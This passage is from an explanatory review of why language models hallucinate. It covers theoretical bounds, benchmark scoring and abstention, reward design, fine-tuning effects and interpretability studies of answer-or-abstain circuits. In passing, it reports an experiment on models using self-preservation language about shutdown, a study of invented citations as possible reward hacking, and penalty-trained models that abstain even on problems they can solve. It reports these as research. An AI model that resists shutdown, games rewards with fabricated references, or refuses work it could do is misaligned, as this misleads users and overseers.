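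If the models had been calibrated, the theorem would have required them to hallucinate nearly every fact at the top of that range. The lower figure is possible because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship, but singletons alone aren't enough to predict a model's hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied a lot between types of model, and chose not to estimate a general formula.

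They next fine-tuned four small transformers, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, on 10,000 different synthetic biographies, each with seven details, including a birth date, a college and an employer. The training sets had monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer monofacts hallucinated less and learned faster. But every set was the same size, so sets with fewer monofacts also repeated their facts more. Some of the benefit may have come from this repetition, which the theorem doesn't address.

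Miao and Kearns also deliberately tried to make the models less calibrated. If the theorem is right, a model can hallucinate much less than its singleton rate only by departing from the distribution of the training text. They trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the training, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, and then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They think the repetition moved probability toward facts the model had learned well, so it sampled uncertain ones less often.

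Miao and Kearns also prompted the model for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday. Its error rate on these stayed about the same after the repetition began, but would have continued to fall without it.

In the two GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. Early repetition made no difference to the T5 models' final hallucination rate, and repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the four models. The 40% reduction may not carry over to the models people use, because most current chat models have the same basic design as GPT-2, while T5 uses a separate network to read its input. The results are still consistent with the theorem, since miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't guarantee that a model reaches it.

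Kalai and colleagues write that this work largely corroborates the relationship. The published version lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, who first proved the bound, so the work isn't entirely independent. The most direct test would be to count singletons in the pretraining data of a large commercial model, which nobody did in these experiments.

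### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, they argue that no language model can be free of hallucinations, whatever its design or training data. They define hallucination very broadly. Under their definition, each prompt has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it gives any other output to at least one prompt.

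Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. They construct a table with a row for each training stage of each model in some collection and a column for each possible prompt. They then define the correct answer to each prompt so that it differs from the answer on the table's diagonal. In this invented example, the correct answer is always the diagonal answer plus one.

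| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong about prompt 0, model 1 about prompt 1, and so on. If we instead define the correct answer to prompt n to differ from the answers that models 0 through n give, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

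The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers to be different from whatever the models output. Real facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, don't depend on what DeepSeek answers. Xu and colleagues do identify real problems that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet, where the number of steps doubles with each extra character. But they acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's abilities, which include most of the false answers that users complain about. Their argument also doesn't cover models that receive extra information from tools such as a search engine or database.

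Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result but dispute its practical importance. A model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still rarely fail in use, if people rarely send those prompts. Suppose users send the first prompt on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 prompts correctly and all the others incorrectly would fail only about once in a million uses.

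Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can get as close to zero as we like, given enough training data with correct answers. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers and returns an empty response to anything else. With an alphabet of 27 characters and prompts of up to 20 characters, this program might need more than $10^{30}$ examples by their formula. They don't propose building it, but they show that no method can do much better in the worst case without some assumptions about language. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, we should look for the reason in the data or the training method rather than in the diagonal argument.

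The simplest reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Their counterexample is a program with a database and a calculator that abstains from every question it can't answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers can avoid hallucinating, although by their own definition "I don't know" would be wrong whenever the listed answer is something else.

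Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows abstention because of $\delta$. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to every birthday question, although the training text always gives the date. The classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects the right date, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. All of the model's probability is above the threshold and none of the training text's is, so $\delta$ is 1. The bound is then slightly below zero, which permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated. Here, "poorly calibrated" means only that its outputs differ from the training distribution. Such a model could still accurately estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right, and use that estimate to decide when to abstain.

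According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that always abstains is an extreme case of the second outcome. A narrower range does not matter to someone who asks for a person's birthday, because they need only one true answer, but it would matter to someone who wants varied suggestions for a story.

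A useful model could in principle avoid nearly all hallucinations by answering what it has learned and abstaining otherwise. The theorems don't rule this out, and they don't explain why assistants still guess after post-training. They may guess partly because common scoring methods reward it.

### Is the transformer to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that the transformer architecture itself causes hallucination. They say it is built to produce coherent text and relates words only to other words, whereas people understand language through time, mood and practical concerns, categories they take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In their view, a transformer cannot stop or abstain when it lacks an answer, so it has to continue with fluent text.

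A transformer has to produce another token, but its tokens can spell out "I don't know" or end the response. Training determines how probable those tokens are. Ackermann and Emanuilov mention that fine-tuning penalises refusals. This penalty is part of training, so it could change without redesigning the model.

Their evidence is also thin. They present one GPT-4 output for each of seven categories. In one, the prompt puts a flashlight in a drawer and its batteries on a shelf, and the model places the flashlight on the shelf. That is a clear error, but others are only odd continuations of a story, such as a man who picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. They also ran an experiment on twelve models, with ten trials in each of three conditions. Ten of the twelve models used more self-preservation language when a fictional history of reasoning came before a statement about shutting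 the model down. This experiment measures how models write about being shut down, not whether they answer factual questions correctly.

Miao and Kearns' bigram models are stronger counterevidence. They have no attention heads or layers, yet they produced false film facts at rates that rose with the monofact rate. A transformer is therefore not necessary for hallucination. Its design can still add errors, as the letter-counting example shows, and a better design might remove those errors.

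### What the theorem leaves open about a single prompt

The error rate in the theorem is an average. If $F(c)$ is the failure rate of prompt $c$, counting only false responses as undesired, then

$$\text{err} = \sum_c \mu(c)\,F(c)$$

An average failure rate of 0.18 could mean that every birthday question fails 18% of the time, or that 18% of the questions always fail and the rest never do. An engineer would deal with these cases very differently, but the theorem doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't show which prompts fail (a question about a singleton may well get the right answer), which false answer a model will give, or which weights produce that answer.

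For example, the wrong answers to the PGGB question could have several causes, all consistent with the bound, and the answers don't show which is correct. The Production Guild of Great Britain might be missing from a model's training data under those initials. It might appear once, or often enough that a better model would have retained it. The initials might also have several meanings in the data, with no way for the model to tell which one the user wants. The models that answered were assistants that had been through post-training, so their $\delta$ may be large and the bound may guarantee nothing about them.

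Correcting a single prompt can also have little effect on the average error rate. If an edit reduces the failure rate of one prompt $c$ from 1 to 0 and changes nothing else, the overall error rate falls by only $\mu(c)$, the share of all questions that use exactly that prompt, which is close to zero for a rare question. The edit can fix the failure on that prompt and still leave the model almost as likely as before to invent a birthday when asked about someone else.

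## Why do models still guess after further training?

Developers can use post-training to remove the guesses that pretraining leaves behind, for example by rewarding a model for answering "I don't know". Yet three assistants invented meanings for PGGB. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to how models are scored. Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so a model scores better by guessing, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

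### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing a person's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that answering still beats abstaining when it is uncertain which answers the grader will accept. As long as the grader accepts at least one plausible answer and never accepts an abstention, some answer has a positive chance of scoring.

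A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, an evaluator therefore sets

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. If it is 70% sure, its expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain and score 0. An evaluator could instead give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Both schemes reward the same choices, because subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.25 gives the original scores of 1, 0 and −3.

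The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. An invented acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. Error penalties are an old idea, but evaluators have usually applied them without stating them in the prompt. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

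### What popular benchmarks reward

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and leaderboards rank models by their scores on them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included tests of multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics, as well as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, which probably applies to "I don't know", but a fair response with some factual errors should get a 5 or 6.

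The survey covers a small, hand-picked group. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But those questions don't count toward the leaderboard the collection's website shows first.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that a model's accuracy can leave out a lot about its performance. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two OpenAI models, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

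| Model | Scoring rule in the prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. (OpenAI's summary of the research gives somewhat different figures from an earlier test, but the pattern is the same.) When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred than it had without the instruction but got only about 6 more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

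With a penalty of 1 point per error, the first two rows give average scores of −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored slightly higher by never answering, which gives a score of 0, although it had not been told about a penalty.

### A consistency check under different scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring affects the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, they asked four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The paper lists the models as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

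For the consistency check, each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. If not, it returned "I don't know". GPT-4.1 graded the results. The table shows the results for questions that didn't mention scoring. The errors and abstentions come from subtracting the published scores, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

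| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with | No answer, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because two answers can disagree even when one is right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check.

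The next table gives average scores per question under three other conditions.

| Model | Penalty 1, unstated: without and with the check | Penalty 0, stated: without and with | Penalty 1, stated: without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

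A penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worth adopting, because the check then helps every model whether or not the question states the rule. The models also adjust to the rule when it is stated. Even without the check, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues emphasise that, when the scoring rules are stated, the check helps even if errors carry no penalty. But abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so in that case they replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains in the middle column come from the second attempt, and don't show that a method which abstains can win on accuracy.

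They also stated penalties of 3 and 9, which make answering worthwhile only above 75% and 90% confidence. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. When the question didn't mention scoring, about 72% of Gemini's answers were right, the closest any model came to the 75% needed to break even at a penalty of 3. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

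### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Other tests suggest that stating the rule often has less effect than it did in this case study. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered wrongly more than 10% of the time, even though a 100-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The case study tested different models and used SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. Either difference could explain why its models abstained more.

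Wording can also matter more than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve scored below a model that always abstains. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91% of questions. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, raising the threshold also lowered the rate slightly.

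The models may guess because they can't estimate how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, along with the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some of them partly relied on their own estimate instead of Moon's, which makes the result harder to interpret. The models were also much smaller than those in the *Nature* study, and a larger open model, OLMo 2 32B, scored higher at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

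A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, with a program that estimates the probability that an answer is right and withholds the answer if the estimate is too low. Moon's version answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. It needed questions with known answers to calibrate the estimates. When Moon calibrated it on one dataset and used it on another that asked about more obscure facts, it scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

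### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also add errors directly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Researchers had long suspected that if those answers contain facts the model didn't learn in earlier training, it learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

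The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training as performance on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. When every training fact was unknown, its accuracy on test questions was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

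They fitted a simple formula to the results, in percentage points:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact hurt performance about as much as learning a known fact helped it.

This fits the idea that the model was learning to guess, but later work points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Accuracy on facts the models had known fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If fine-tuning simply taught the model to answer without knowledge, both kinds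 of name should reduce accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar feature vectors. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may start to place Milan there too. They reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by also penalising the model for moving away from the probabilities it had assigned earlier in training, and it still learned the new facts. Forgetting therefore seems a better explanation than a learned habit of guessing for errors on facts a model once knew. But they counted only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so fine-tuning could still make a model answer unfamiliar questions that it would otherwise have declined to answer.

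### Rewards for right answers and for confidence

Reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as an accuracy benchmark, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, but here the score directly changes the model's weights. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training could make models decline unanswerable mathematics problems more than 80% less often. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

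Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so $\lambda$ plays the same role as $L$ above. They trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each copy with a different value of $\lambda$. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong, and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a different model's errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. These experiments show that the reward can cause guessing, at least in small models on problems with checkable answers.

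Too large a penalty can teach a model to abstain even on problems it could solve. At $\lambda = 20$, the puzzle model abstained on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar effect on school mathematics with a model that initially got 70% of its answers right. When the reward for "I don't know" was sufficiently higher than the average reward for an attempt, the model learned to answer no more than a fifth of the problems. Early in training, the reward can favour abstaining in general before the model has learned which problems it can solve.

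Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence, $q$, after each answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the outcome. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states 30%, the average is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$, and it is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

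Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the confidence reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the confidence reward. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.21 after training with the confidence reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a correct answer.

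This reward does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with honestly low confidence still scores slightly above zero, so the model can keep giving false answers as long as it labels them as doubtful. Someone still has to set a confidence threshold below which the user doesn't see the answer. On mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that training with a direct penalty produced better scores than this approach when errors counted heavily against the score.

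### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

None of this shows that public benchmarks are the reason commercial assistants guess. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in their case study, where they changed prompts and scoring without training any models.

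The reinforcement learning experiments support one part of the argument, that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, but they don't show that leaderboards led companies to choose such rewards. Companies might use these rewards even without leaderboards, because they are simple and improve reasoning. GPT-5-mini also fits the argument poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and had lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Developers can evidently accept a lower score on at least one benchmark in exchange for fewer errors.

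In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of the incentive in twelve open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models. But the increase wasn't concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to invent one would be strongest. The models might instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

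Some developers now publish scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer and so favours guessing only above 50% confidence. A drop in guessing after developers adopt such scores would support Kalai and colleagues' argument, but other changes between models would make the effect of the scoring hard to isolate.

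## What inside the model decides whether it answers or abstains?

Rewards in training can make guessing more or less common. For a model to guess when a user asks about PGGB, something in its computation has to make "Perfect" a more probable first word than the "I" of "I don't know". Researchers look for it by recording the numbers inside a model as it reads a question. These recordings only show what correlates with abstaining, so in the more informative experiments, researchers also change some of the numbers and check whether the response changes.

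### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the feature vector at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sentiment.

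Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of these features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect the response, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the feature vector by hand:

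$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ sets how much of $d$ to add. Adding the "unknown" feature made the assistant version of the smaller model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also on a question about a well-known player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, when it had previously abstained. The additions were about twice as long as the feature vector, which is a very large change, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

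The autoencoder was trained on the pretrained model, but its features also changed the assistant's behaviour. Post-training therefore seems to have connected abstention to a signal that already existed. The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads carry facts from the name to the last token, and they attend less to unfamiliar names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name even when it was familiar.

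### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku that seem to be active by default whenever the prompt has the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known entities and known answers suppress them. When a user asked in a chat what sport Michael Batkin plays, the "can't answer" features led Haiku to apologise and say it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked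 about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball" because the "can't answer" features are suppressed. Anthropic, which makes Haiku, described declining by default as counter-intuitive.

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

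This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it abstained. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question. Weakening them enough made the model abstain. Karpathy's name apparently suppressed the "can't answer" features without supplying a correct title, which left a well-known paper from his field as a plausible continuation.

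Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was unexpectedly not enough to make Haiku abstain, and changes generally had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues suggest they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from the roughly one in four prompts where the method gave satisfying results, so the Karpathy case shows that a half-familiar name can cause a hallucination but not how often it does.

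### Familiarity without abstention

A model can carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A simple classifier using only numbers recorded before the answer began could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But the four models abstained in only two of 2,520 answers.

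Recognising a name also didn't mean having the facts. By a strict standard that required five correct answers out of five, the largest model was right about 19 of the 42 famous athletes and the smallest about none. (The standard also failed some answers that had been cut short.)

Gemma 4 12B does abstain, and familiarity has a large effect on how often. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that changing the feature vector along a single "familiarity" direction in one layer could raise the abstention rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut it on unknown names from 73% to zero. Brzezinka therefore distinguishes the familiarity signal from the policy that turns it into abstention. The Polish models have the signal but hardly any such policy, so teaching them more names would not by itself make them abstain on the names they still don't know.

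### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice at the moment before the first token. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "I", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. If $c$ is the highest-scoring answer token for a prompt $x$ and $a$ is the highest-scoring abstention token, the commit-abstain margin is

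$$\Delta(x) = u_c(x) - u_a(x)$$

where $u$ is the score that the model gives a token before softmax. In the invented PGGB example, "Perfect" scored 1.2 and "I" scored 0.2, so the margin is 1.0 and the model leans towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a positive margin means that the response starts with an answer token. In their tests, the sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began as an answer and then reversed.

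They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions were answerable. The unanswerable ones had no established answer (KUQ), came with a passage that didn't support an answer (SQuAD 2.0), or needed several documents, one of which was missing (MuSiQue).

The margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions. The average AUROC, which is the probability that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment, because the model answers despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable. The models leaned towards abstaining on about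 29% of the answerable questions, so moving the cut-off would have reduced one type of error but increased the other.

The 27% is a rate of unsupported commitment, which can include responses that are not false. For example, one SQuAD question asks which party had many key figures returned to the Scottish Parliament, although the passage says that many of Labour's were not returned. Ministral 3B responded that Labour's key figures did not return. The response is close to the passage and more or less corrects the question, but it counts as unsupported commitment because the dataset labels the question unanswerable.

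### Finding the components behind the margin

Because the attention heads and feed-forward layers all add their outputs to the same feature vector, we can split the margin into one contribution from each component:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (w_c - w_a) \cdot h_k(x)$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is what component $k$ adds at the last token, $w_c$ and $w_a$ are the weights that turn the final feature vector into the two scores, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes towards answering. The split treats the model's final rescaling of the vector as fixed.

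For example, one KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The feed-forward part of layer 19 contributed +8.27. The feed-forward parts of layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to reverse the result.

A large contribution doesn't prove that the decision depends on that component, because later components react to what earlier ones add. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and trained only the gates:

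1. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue from there while also pushing every gate open.
3. Go back to the end of step 1, and continue while pushing every gate closed.

Most gates should open when pushed open and close when pushed closed. A component is "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open when pushed closed, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed when pushed open. The procedure was repeated from ten random starting points, and only components that had the same role in at least eight runs were kept.

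The resulting commit-abstain circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin in 88% of cases.

The procedure assigns the two labels by how a component's contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the paper's worked example, a component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but the procedure labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate improves the model's decisions.

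### Do early components outweigh later ones?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components build up a commitment to answer and later ones often fail to reverse it. The commitment components do tend to come first. In the first 70% of the layers, they outnumbered abstention components by an average of 2.5 to 1, though by only 1.2 to 1 in Gemma 3 4B. Even when the model correctly abstained, the running total of commitment rose at first and dropped sharply only after about 80% of the layers. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the layers and then fell too little to make it abstain.

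Tripling the output of each group had the effects that the labels suggest.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions with a lean towards answering | Answerable questions with a lean towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At far higher multiples, the commitment components nearly eliminated needless abstention, but the abstention components could not eliminate unsupported commitment. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the abstention components are inherently weaker. But the multiples went up to 1,000, which outweighs nearly everything else the next layer receives, so it is hard to know how much this result applies to normal operation.

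Removing components gave messier results. Without the abstention components, 17.1% of the margins switched from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for more than half of the switches to answering, and in four of the ten models more margins switched towards abstaining than towards answering. Without the commitment components, 31.7% of the margins switched to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining, although removing them should have made the models abstain more.

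Nguyen and colleagues explain that the commitment components help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the model loses this distinction without them. That explanation fits the way the gates sorted the components, but it doesn't fit a simple account in which one group promotes answering and another suppresses it. The evidence that these components affect whether the model answers or abstains is much stronger than the evidence for the early-versus-late account.

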